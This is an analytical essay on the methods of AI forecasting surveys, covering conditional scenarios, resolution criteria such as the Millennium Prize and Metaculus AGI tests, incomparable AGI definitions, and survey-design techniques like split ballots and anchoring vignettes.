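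According to a footnote in the survey, worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in more than AI, so the gap between the forecasts for each doesn't isolate AI's causal effect. The survey understates how many jobs AI would eliminate if rapid progress tends to come with a strong economy that draws people into work, and overstates the number if rapid progress tends to come with political turmoil.

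### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some respondents gave forecasts that were inconsistent with each other. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance and, if it happens, a median growth forecast of 4.5%. Growth then has at least a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5%, because it would do so in half of the cases where progress is rapid. But suppose the same person's unconditional forecast is 2.5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. That forecast implies only about a 2% chance of growth above 4.5%.

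In the decomposition, a contradiction like this gives the "not rapid" scenario a negative variance, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues found that between 11% and 21% of economists' sets of forecasts were incoherent in this way, depending on the question and the date. The proportion tended to be higher among the public and lower among superforecasters. Some cases may result from fitting normal distributions to the forecasts, since a person's real beliefs need not follow one.

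Incoherence may arise because people answer the two questions separately. They might make the unconditional forecast by extending the line on the chart of past growth, which the survey displayed prominently. They might then think about robots and automated laboratories when forecasting for the rapid scenario, without going back to widen their first forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data.

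The decomposition left out the incoherent sets of answers, which may have affected the result. A contradiction is most likely when someone considers rapid progress fairly probable, expects it to change growth a lot and gives a narrow unconditional range. The exclusion would therefore tend to remove the people whose forecasts depend most on the scenario. The estimated share of variance between scenarios could be too low as a result, though nobody can tell by how much without seeing the excluded answers.

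### Taking the premise literally

A respondent may also understand the scenario and still not forecast as if it were true. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that after two years of work on the economics of AI, he realised he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that "things would go bananas". If a specialist can work on the subject for two years without taking the idea literally, survey respondents may also fail to do so in eight hours.

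A respondent who only partly accepts the premise might give an answer between two forecasts. For example, a respondent might expect 6% growth if they took rapid progress literally, while their usual forecast is 2.5%. If they gave the 6% forecast a quarter of the weight and their usual forecast the rest, they would answer 3.4%, close to the economists' median of 3.3%. An economist who fully accepts the premise but expects adoption to be slow could give the same answer.

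Forecasts for different kinds of work hint at what respondents assumed. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and administrative worker. Yet the median economist expected business and analytical jobs to make up 20% to 21% of the labour force in 2050 in that scenario, about the same as the 20.4% of 2025, though the labour force would be smaller. AI experts expected 18% and superforecasters 16%. It is hard to see why these jobs would keep their share for twenty years after AI could do so many of them better and at no greater cost.

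Economists can defend these forecasts by arguing that firms might invent new office jobs, laws might require a human to approve decisions, and customers might prefer to deal with people. The forecast for care and service jobs, which the median economist expected to grow to 57% of the labour force, is even easier to defend, since many people would want a human nurse however good the robots were. So the forecasts don't prove that economists ignored the premise. Researchers could find out more by asking respondents, straight after the forecast, which office tasks people still did better than AI in the world they had assumed. Anyone who named many such tasks would have been forecasting for a different scenario from the one they were given.

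### Faster AI research as the condition

METR's pilot with AI forecasting specialists and superforecasters used a narrower condition than the rapid scenario: a threefold acceleration in "effective compute". Effective compute rises fourfold if a developer uses twice as much computing power and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given result.

This condition concerns a single quantity, so respondents did not have to weigh unlike tasks, such as writing novels and plumbing, against each other. But it is hard to measure when an old model and a new one differ greatly in ability. METR therefore based the definition on a hypothetical panel of experts, who would compare the models' economic value using benchmarks and other tests.

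The specialists gave the acceleration a median chance of 20% before 2029, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Respondents then assumed various results that AI might achieve in research. When they assumed that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration.

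A different condition had little effect. When respondents assumed that AI would outscore people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, neither group learned much, because many already expected this by 2027. The reason is mathematical. If R is the assumed result:

P(acceleration given R) ≤ P(acceleration) ÷ P(R)

A superforecaster who gives acceleration an 8% chance and the benchmark result a 90% chance can raise the acceleration forecast to at most 8.9% when told that the result has happened. A condition is informative only if respondents are unsure whether it will come true, so scenarios that researchers reuse become less informative as AI approaches the level they describe.

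Specialists and superforecasters remained far apart on extreme events, such as global energy use doubling within a year, even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, but the superforecasters had started so low that their increase was tiny in absolute terms. For example, if a specialist's forecast doubles from 18% to 36% and a superforecaster's doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%, the gap between them also doubles.

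The two groups read the condition differently, with the specialists more inclined to take it as implying AGI. The gap between their forecasts therefore only superficially resembles what Karger and colleagues found, which was that people disagree about consequences even after assuming the same AI progress. The condition defined the speed of progress precisely but not what AI could do at the end of it, which respondents needed to know to forecast its effects.

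### AI forecasters and conditional questions

Researchers may soon be able to put such questions to AI systems that forecast. Alexander reports that the best of these systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected a better measurement within a few months.

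AI might also help separate causal forecasts from conditional ones. A forecaster could consider every combination of the condition and other relevant facts, such as whether investment is high or a war has begun, and then compare futures that differ only in the condition. Ten true-or-false facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to consider but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

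Such forecasts are hard to check, since nobody can rerun 2030 with slower AI. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing and play on many times to measure the effect of that change. They can then see whether an AI forecaster predicts that effect or merely what usually accompanies the change. A game is much simpler than an economy, so good results would not show that AI can predict what rapid progress would do to growth, but consistently poor results would be a good reason not to rely on its answers to that question.

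## Criteria that settle whether a scenario came true

No simple count can settle whether AI progress was "rapid", so researchers have to write down in advance what would show that a scenario came true. Good resolution criteria let them score forecasts years later without arguing about what the question meant.

Decision analysts check their questions with the clarity test. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but makes no judgment calls. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein illustrated the idea in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975) with the price of wheat. The clairvoyant can't give "the price of wheat in 1974" without knowing the kind of wheat, the quantity, the day and the exchange, but could give the closing price of 10,000 bushels of durum wheat on a named day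 at a named exchange. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, later made the test a standard part of decision analysis.

### What the clairvoyant would have to ask

A phrase can fail the test for several reasons, which need different fixes. In 2002, Regan, Colyvan and Burgman drew up a classification for ecologists that separates vague, ambiguous and underspecified terms, among others.

Vague terms have borderline cases. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI writes "respectable short stories", but some stories would not clearly fall on either side. More facts about such a story wouldn't settle whether it counts as respectable, so researchers have to choose a cutoff, such as acceptance by a named magazine.

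A term can be ambiguous even if each of its meanings is clear. The moderate scenario has robots that "can navigate any home in the US". This could mean that one robot can navigate every home, or that each home can be navigated by at least one robot, perhaps one model for flats and another for farmhouses. To remove the ambiguity, researchers only need to say which they mean.

A term is underspecified if it leaves out something the answer depends on, even if it includes an exact number. The rapid scenario describes robo-taxis as "99.9% safer than human-piloted cars" without specifying whether safety means fewer deaths, injuries or crashes, or whether to count them per mile or per trip.

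Even a question that passes the test may be impossible to answer in practice. Suppose researchers choose deaths per mile as the measure. US traffic kills slightly more than one person per 100 million miles, so robo-taxis would have to average about one death per 80 billion miles. To show this with 95% confidence, they would need to drive roughly 240 billion miles without a single death, about a thirteenth of all the driving Americans do in a year. A panel voting in December 2030 probably wouldn't know the answer, even though the clairvoyant would. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so counting them would require far fewer miles.

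### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP asked experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

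Whether AI has solved a mathematical prize problem looks easy to settle, since a proof either exists or doesn't, and AI has now produced more than one. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), an internal OpenAI model proved in September 2026 that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases behave, can develop a singularity in finite time. Freiberger's *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (2026) explains that the prize question was whether physically meaningful solutions to these equations always exist. Scott's *Anthropic's Claude AI Credited With Cracking A 166-Year-Old Mathematical Prize Problem* (2026) credits Claude with proving the Riemann hypothesis in November.

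LEAP's rule, however, requires more than a proof. Murphy and colleagues require credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify that AI helped substantially. Without such reports, the answer is "No". According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), the prizes were still unclaimed in early December 2026, and OpenAI had said it would not seek the Navier–Stokes prize. The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have announced an answer yet.

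The Clay Institute can award its prize only once a solution has been published for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so a proof from autumn 2026 could not win by the end of 2027. This delay is unlikely to matter for the 2040 question, but it could decide the 2027 one. LEAP's rule requires only a report that a solution exists, so a statement from the Clay Institute might be enough. If the forecasters' institute waited for a prize instead, the official answer for 2027 would be "No", even though AI had solved the problem more than a year earlier.

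That choice would greatly change how accurate some forecasts look. Todd, a panel member, gave a 7% chance for December 2027 and now calls it "woefully off". Under the quadratic rule, where a perfect score is 1, that forecast scores 0.14 if the answer is "Yes" and 0.995 if it is "No".

The words "substantially assist" also mattered. Daily Baltic reports that about 10,000 AI agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not supply expertise in the subject. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. Unpublished research by outside mathematicians is also in dispute. If LEAP had asked only whether AI would "solve" a problem, the answer could have depended on who did what during those 88 hours. The longer phrase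 can cover both descriptions of the work.

Assistance also needs a definition. Five mathematicians from the relevant field would vote on whether AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The last condition is counterfactual, so a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen might still not know what mathematicians would have proved without AI. The question as a whole still passes the clarity test, because the clairvoyant can foresee the vote.

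A similar question on the prediction market Manifold, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, has a stricter rule. It requires a peer-reviewed paper, or a submission that the Clay Institute has officially accepted, showing that an AI system generated the proof. The two questions could therefore resolve differently on the same proof, and a reader who compared only their headlines would not know why.

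### Prize-worthy novels and game-changing technologies

Even someone who knew every future review and sales figure couldn't say whether an AI's novel was of Pulitzer calibre. The rapid scenario specifies the standards of 2025, but not whose standards to use. The people who award the prize don't always agree either. In 2012 the jury nominated three novels, and the board gave the prize to none of them.

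Researchers could replace the phrase with an experiment. Five former jurors could read unpublished novels, some by AI and some by established writers, without knowing which were which, and say whether each deserved to be a finalist. The scenario would count as true if at least three of them said yes to an AI's novel. This criterion is clear, but the result could change with different jurors or with the number of novels AI may submit. Picking the best of a thousand drafts takes skill, so the criterion would also have to say whether a person may do it.

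"Game-changing technologies" is harder to repair, because at the end of 2030 it may be too early to tell. LEAP's scenarios concern only what AI can do, but a technology is game-changing only once people use it. A battery material that AI invents in 2029 might be in every car by 2045, or it might never leave the laboratory because it costs too much to make. Researchers could instead require a working battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as the best of 2025. The clairvoyant would have few questions about that criterion, but it would miss a cancer cure and every other important invention its writers had not thought of.

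The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that it would not resolve its question about the Technological Richter Scale, which it considers "inherently subjective", and offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations. The prizes encourage thoughtful explanations but don't reward accurate forecasts.

### Metaculus's tests for general AI

Metaculus has tried to define general AI through concrete tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks when a single system will pass four of them. A companion question about "general" AI has four harder ones, most of which appear in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a copy from February 2026. The table gives the tests in condensed form:

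| Question | Test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The contest no longer exists |
| Weakly general | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to | Saturated |
| Weakly general | A score in the top quarter on SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Models score high enough, but probably break the limit on training data |
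| Weakly general | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No well-known result for a leading model |
| General | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No generally accepted pass |
| General | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions | No well-known demonstration |
| General | 90% on exam questions from many fields | Saturated |
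| General | 90% on interview-level programming problems from a 2021 dataset | Developers rarely report results for new models |

Both questions apparently remain open. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI.

Most of the arguments have been about the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 LessWrong post, describes the final round, in which each of four judges questioned every chatbot for 25 minutes alongside a human rival. A chatbot that fooled half of the judges would have won silver, but none ever did. The contest was last held in 2019, in a format without judges, so Metaculus has to decide what type of test would have won a medal. Its administrators ruled that the test must be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed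 judges. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, resolved as "Ambiguous".

The LessWrong post also points out that a perfect imitation could lose by bad luck. If four judges can only guess, the chance that at least two of them guess wrong is 11 in 16, or 69%, so a perfectly humanlike machine would miss the medal almost a third of the time. A much weaker machine, which each judge detects three times out of four, would win the medal 26% of the time and have a 78% chance of at least one medal in five contests. Anthony's criterion guards against this by requiring a system to pass "reliably". The question about general AI accepts a single demonstration, which favours developers who try often.

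In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, reportedly considered three of the four weaker tests passed, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But the question requires a single system, and these are three different models. The best-known Turing test of GPT-4.5 also used five-minute conversations with ordinary participants as judges, which is much easier to pass than 25 minutes with an expert.

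Some of the conditions can exclude a system that has the ability being forecast. One is the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data. Leading models have probably read far more than that, and their developers rarely say exactly what the data included. People who forecast a later date partly because of this limit would have good reason to object if it were ignored, even if ignoring it would seem harmless to someone who just wants to know whether AI can do school mathematics. In the Turing test, a judge can identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer forbids. The chatbot can also reveal that it is a machine by stating a fact few people know, such as the exact population of Norway.

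A system that is not general could also pass the tests. Someone could train one model on schemas, SAT problems and the Atari game until it passed, and it might be useless for anything else. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the same worry about the harder question, and seven traders gave a 76% chance that it is too weak. The market's own criterion is less precise than the one it checks, because the market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

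The question's name also matters. Metaculus originally asked about the "first Artificial General Intelligence system" and later changed this to "weakly general AI system", which better describes four fairly modest tests. An old headline about when forecasters expected AGI may have reported their dates for passing tests such as the Atari game and the SAT.

### Tests that stop measuring what their authors meant

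A system can pass a test without having much of the ability the test was meant to measure. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure how well a system learns something new. It consists of visual puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) drew only a few forecasters, whose median was 2026, but the question resolved in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that o3 scored 3% on the next version, which people can still solve.

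The low score on the second version shows that 85% on the first was a poor sign of the broader ability. Chollet's team made the second version harder on purpose, so o3 may still have learned something general. AI has since made progress on the broader ability too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the third version in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, using software that lets the model keep notes. A criterion that names a test but not a budget or the permitted software leaves out details that could decide whether the scenario came true.

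Some tests go out of use before the forecast date. In *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, elifland (2022) asked about QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Forecasters expected 80.6 by January 2025, but the official result was 69.7. AI may have been worse at reading than they expected, or developers may have stopped submitting their newest models to an old test. The forecasters lost points in either case. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a question about 2030 will probably outlast any benchmark its writers choose in 2026.

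LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, has rules for settling the answer when published scores are not enough. If the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI, changes the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute will pay for a test on the original ones. If nobody has published results in the year before the forecast date, for example because models already score above 90%, at least three outside experts will help to settle the answer. The institute can also adjust or reject a score if the model trained on the problems. The median expert had expected 75% by 2030, but Todd reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026, so the institute may well need the rule for missing results, though the experts should find it easy to agree with a score that high.

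Official statistics can change as well. The institute asked what share of US working hours AI would assist and gave respondents a starting figure of 2% from an economics paper. A later version of the paper put the starting figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% for 2030 had implied a ninefold increase and now implied slightly more than a fourfold one, although nobody had changed their forecast. Naming a particular edition of the source avoids some of this trouble, but the question may then resolve on a figure everyone knows to be wrong.

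### Precision and relevance

Finding out who forecasts well takes many questions, and precise criteria make it practical to settle them all. If someone gives a 70% chance to events that happen 60% of the time, researchers need about 170 separate outcomes to have a good chance of detecting the error, and they could not convene a jury of novelists or mathematicians for each one. Precise criteria also prevent forecasters from deciding afterwards that they were right. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes nine predictions, the last of which is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report never defines AGI, so nobody will know how to grade the prediction. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, announced "the AGI era". According to Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive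 Yesterday?*, this was a claim about history and not the result of a measurement.

One argument for looser criteria is that people rarely care about the test itself. Governments, for example, don't need to know when a robot will build a model Ferrari. A loose criterion also lets judges use what they have learned since the question was written, while a list of tests from 2020 reflects what people then thought would be hard for AI. Precise criteria don't always settle arguments either, because forecasters can benefit from an unexpected reading of the fine print. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus "are constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

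Loose criteria can work better than the clarity test suggests. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra scored ten predictions Cotra had made in January about what AI would do that year. By August, Cotra could give a fairly confident verdict on eight of them, although several contained vague phrases such as "decent visual novel". For example, AI had completed a Pokémon game but had plainly not organised a wedding for 100 guests. The two unclear cases were a children's birthday party, on which the two AI models that helped with the scoring disagreed, and a paper good enough for a leading mathematics or computer science journal. AI had solved more than a dozen open problems, but perhaps couldn't explain its work well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics and considered the prediction "beaten in spirit". It helped that Cotra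 knew what the predictions were supposed to mean, which a panel judging someone else's scenario would not.

Cotra also notes that precise criteria are especially prone to bias, because tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. Developers can train a system on anything that a computer can score. Researchers who choose criteria for being easy to settle will tend to choose abilities that arrive early, and a forecast of those criteria will make AI as a whole seem to be advancing faster than it is.

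Using several criteria helps, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will have some broad ability by 2030. A precise test has a 70% chance of recording a pass if AI has the ability, since nobody may run the test, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that AI has the ability once the results are in:

| Result | Chance that AI has the ability |
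|---|---|
| One test, passed | 60% |
| One test, not passed | 14% |
| Two tests, both passed | 84% |
| Two tests, one passed | 36% |
| Two tests, neither passed | 6% |

Passing two tests removes most of the doubt that remains after passing one, but this assumes that the tests go wrong independently. If both are short, tidy and scored by a computer, the same training could produce a false pass on each, and the second would add almost no evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals rather than relying on any single measure. The combination is most useful when the signals have different weaknesses.

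To decide whether an AI has written a Pulitzer-calibre novel, researchers could use a blind reading by former jurors, the number of copies that openly AI-written novels sell, or a panel's vote on the scenario's original phrase. Sales figures are exact and easy to collect, but they would also rise if readers bought the books out of curiosity. The jurors would judge quality directly, but only for a few books. The panel would answer the question people care about, but its members might not have read any of the novels. Forecasters should give a separate probability for each criterion, because a single forecast that most of them will be met would not show which ones they doubted.

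## Making scenarios comparable across studies

ESPAI's combined forecast from 2023 put high-level machine intelligence in 2047, and LEAP's median superforecaster in spring 2026 gave the same year for AGI. The match is a coincidence, because the questions differed. ESPAI's milestone requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people, while LEAP's covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a person. LEAP's respondents also had to assume that AGI would arrive before 2100 when they named a year, and ESPAI's respondents did not.

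### What each milestone requires

The Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's result in June 2026. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. Respondents first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then forecast the year, assuming that this would happen. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

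A footnote on the same page defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher human standard, drops the requirement to cover every occupation and leaves out cost. Someone who quotes 2050 with the footnote's definition will attach the date to the wrong milestone.

Definitions elsewhere vary just as much. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. METR defines AGI as AI that automates nearly all non-physical work as well as experts do it, even complex projects that last months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this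 as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Milestone | Unit | Human standard | Physical work | Cost | Adoption | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions | Typical person | Not excluded | Not stated | Not required | Science continues without major disruption |
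| High-level machine intelligence (ESPAI) | Every task | Human workers | Included | Below people's | Not required | Science continues without major disruption |
| Full automation of labor (ESPAI) | Every occupation | Human workers | Included | Below people's | Not required | None |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Four tests | Varies by test | Excluded | Not stated | Not required | None |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Four harder tests | Varies by test | Included, as assembling a model car | Not stated | Not required | None |
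| AGI (LEAP) | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Excluded | Up to five times people's | System must be on sale | For the year: most panelists agree before 2100 |
| Rapid progress (LEAP) | Examples from five domains | From ordinary professionals to prize-winners | Included | Up to a 2025 salary for the same time | Not required | None |
| AGI (METR) | Vast majority of non-physical work | Expert | Excluded | Not stated | Unclear, as "automates" could mean ability or use | None |
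| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | One company's coding | The company's own engineers | Excluded | For the company to weigh | Depends on what the company would prefer | None |

Even LEAP's questions use different cost criteria. An AI that did all office work superbly at three times a professional's salary would meet the criterion for AGI but not the one for the rapid scenario.

### Which dates can be compared

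The assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 makes LEAP's dates look earlier than they otherwise would. The table shows the adjustment for someone who holds all the median expert's views:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, around seven years after the published median. This is approximate because medians from different people don't combine exactly, but it is a fairer figure to compare with ESPAI's 2047.

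A milestone that requires everything another requires and more cannot come first. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would almost certainly satisfy LEAP's definition of AGI, so AGI should have the earlier date. Yet LEAP's date for AGI is about ten years later than ESPAI's date for such machines, even though LEAP asked in 2026, after three more years of rapid progress. The answer format can't explain the gap either, because LEAP's respondents named years, and in ESPAI the people who named years gave earlier dates than those who gave probabilities.

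Several other differences between the surveys could explain the gap between the two dates. LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists. These experts had to allow for wars and other disruptions to science, and for a panel that might be slow to agree. The phrase "human workers" may also have made ESPAI's respondents think of average workers, not the top tenth. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed, so the two dates are not evidence that experts became more cautious between 2023 and 2026.

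Older surveys also used different milestones. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person by 2040 to 2050. In ESPAI's first round, in 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The second milestone is much harder, so the later date doesn't necessarily show growing scepticism.

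Comparing forecasts within a single question is much safer. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave medians of 2050 and 2047. Both groups read the same definition in the same weeks, so the wording cannot explain the small gap unless they interpreted it differently. Comparisons over time also work if the same people answer the same question, because new wording cannot have caused any change in their forecasts. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated, with the same text, its question about where AI will stand on the Technological Richter Scale in 2040. Among panelists who answered both times, the expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

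Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in forecasts are reliable even where the dates are not, because forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions of AGI. They did so between 2022 and 2023, but between 2016 and 2022 ESPAI's dates for tasks and occupations moved in opposite directions. A trend is convincing when it appears under several definitions.

### Varying the wording at random

Split-ballot experiments, which randomly assign respondents to different wordings of a question, are much older than AI surveys. In one that Donald Rugg reported in a 1941 article, 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Not allowing something and forbidding it are logically the same, so the 16-point gap had to come from the choice of verb.

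The number of people needed depends on how much answers vary. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, it is roughly:

People per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest effect of interest)²

LEAP had 231 experts in February 2026. If their answers for a scenario have a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers could reliably detect a difference of 5.6 points between two groups of about 115. Because LEAP is a panel, they can also adjust for each person's earlier answers. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, this adjustment reduces the detectable difference to about 4 points.

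Such experiments can also show that a detail hardly matters. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, people predicted the outcomes of three trials in development economics. The researchers randomly varied whether respondents saw small or large reference values, answered in raw units or standard deviations, typed a number or moved a slider, and had a slider with narrow or wide bounds. The forecasts were mostly robust to these changes, but wider slider bounds were associated with higher forecasts. This is a reason to test the range of answers offered in AI scenarios before testing punctuation or layout.

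The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published any results from the LEAP wording tests that Murphy mentioned in November 2025. Its summaries of the spring and summer 2026 waves contain only forecasts. Until the test results are published, readers can't know how much LEAP's figures depend on wording.

In a factorial vignette, researchers vary several features of a description at once, choosing each at random. For the rapid scenario, they could vary the software skill, the robots, the scientific ability, the cost and the label, with two options for each, which makes 32 versions. With 706 respondents from the public, only about 22 people would read each version, but researchers could still find the effect of the robots by comparing the 353 or so people whose text had capable robots with everyone else. The other features would be balanced between the two groups, so one survey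 could measure five effects about as precisely as five separate split ballots of the same size.

The design is much weaker at showing whether one feature's effect depends on another. If good robots change forecasts only when the software is also good, detecting that takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Some random combinations may also make no sense, such as a robot that can repair any boiler but can't load a dishwasher.

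Factorial vignettes have passed an unusually direct test against real votes. Some Swiss towns used to hold secret ballots on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants, and voters received leaflets describing each applicant. In 2015 Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto compared these votes with a survey about invented applicants with randomly chosen characteristics. The characteristics had similar effects in both, and the survey matched the votes best when people judged two applicants side by side. This is good evidence that the method works for choices, but not that it works equally well for forecasts.

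In the economists' survey, varying the capability domains at random would mainly help to separate conditions that the rapid scenario bundles together. Karger and colleagues had respondents divide 100 points among research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics according to their economic importance. Random variation would reveal the same priorities in the growth forecasts themselves. But only 66 economists gave growth forecasts, and the middle half of their forecasts under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. With one answer from each economist, the survey could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 percentage points or more, which is larger than the 0.7-point difference between the median forecasts for moderate and rapid progress. Each economist would therefore have to judge several scenarios, as respondents did in METR's pilot, so that their general optimism or pessimism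 would cancel out.

### Rating the same fixed cases

Two people can read the same scenario and still use its label differently. Anchoring vignettes, which are unrelated to anchoring bias, measure this difference. Everyone rates the same few cases, and researchers use these ratings to work out how each person uses the scale.

King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 with a question about how much say people have in government. Respondents in China reported more say than respondents in Mexico, although Mexican voters had just removed a party that had governed for about seventy years. Both groups rated invented people too, from one with real influence to one who could not vote and suffered in silence. Many Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of the powerless person. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with the ratings that respondent gave the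 invented people, the order of the two countries reversed.

LEAP could use the method to find out what panelists mean by "moderate". Take two invented panelists who both expect moderate progress by 2030 and who rate three fixed cases:

| Fixed case | Panelist A | Panelist B |
|---|---|---|
| AI as it was in December 2025 | Slow | Slow |
| AI that does any week-long software job, with robots that cannot manage an ordinary kitchen | Slow | Rapid |
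| The same AI, with robots that do housework faster than people | Rapid | Rapid |
| Their own forecast for 2030 | Moderate | Moderate |

Panelist A expects AI to end up between the second and third cases, and Panelist B between the first and second. This disagreement doesn't appear in their original answers. Asking the panel to rate the same cases again in 2030 would also show whether its standards had changed since the forecasts.

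The correction rests on two assumptions. People must understand each fixed case in the same way, and they must apply the same standard to the cases as to their own answer. Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions in 2011 on older people in England who had rated their own health. Neither held for physical functioning. With AI, the first assumption is doubtful because readers may fill in missing details about the fixed cases, just as they do with the scenarios. Short cases about a single ability leave fewer details to fill in.

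### Asking what people understood

In a cognitive interview, someone answers a draft question while thinking aloud, and the interviewer then asks what particular words meant to them. If a fifth of respondents misread a question, ten interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in twenty misreads it, the chance is 40%. Interviews are therefore good for finding common misreadings before a survey begins, but they can't show how much a misreading changes the average answer.

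Schober and Conrad showed in 1997 how much the accuracy of survey answers can depend on explaining what a term covers. They gave people descriptions of invented households and asked questions from official surveys, such as whether the household had bought furniture. When it was unclear whether something counted, such as a floor lamp, people whose interviewers could only repeat the question answered correctly 28% of the time. When interviewers could explain the official definition, the figure was 87%, though the interviews took much longer. AI scenarios contain many terms, such as "freelance software engineering" and "any home", that seem clear until someone has to decide what they include.

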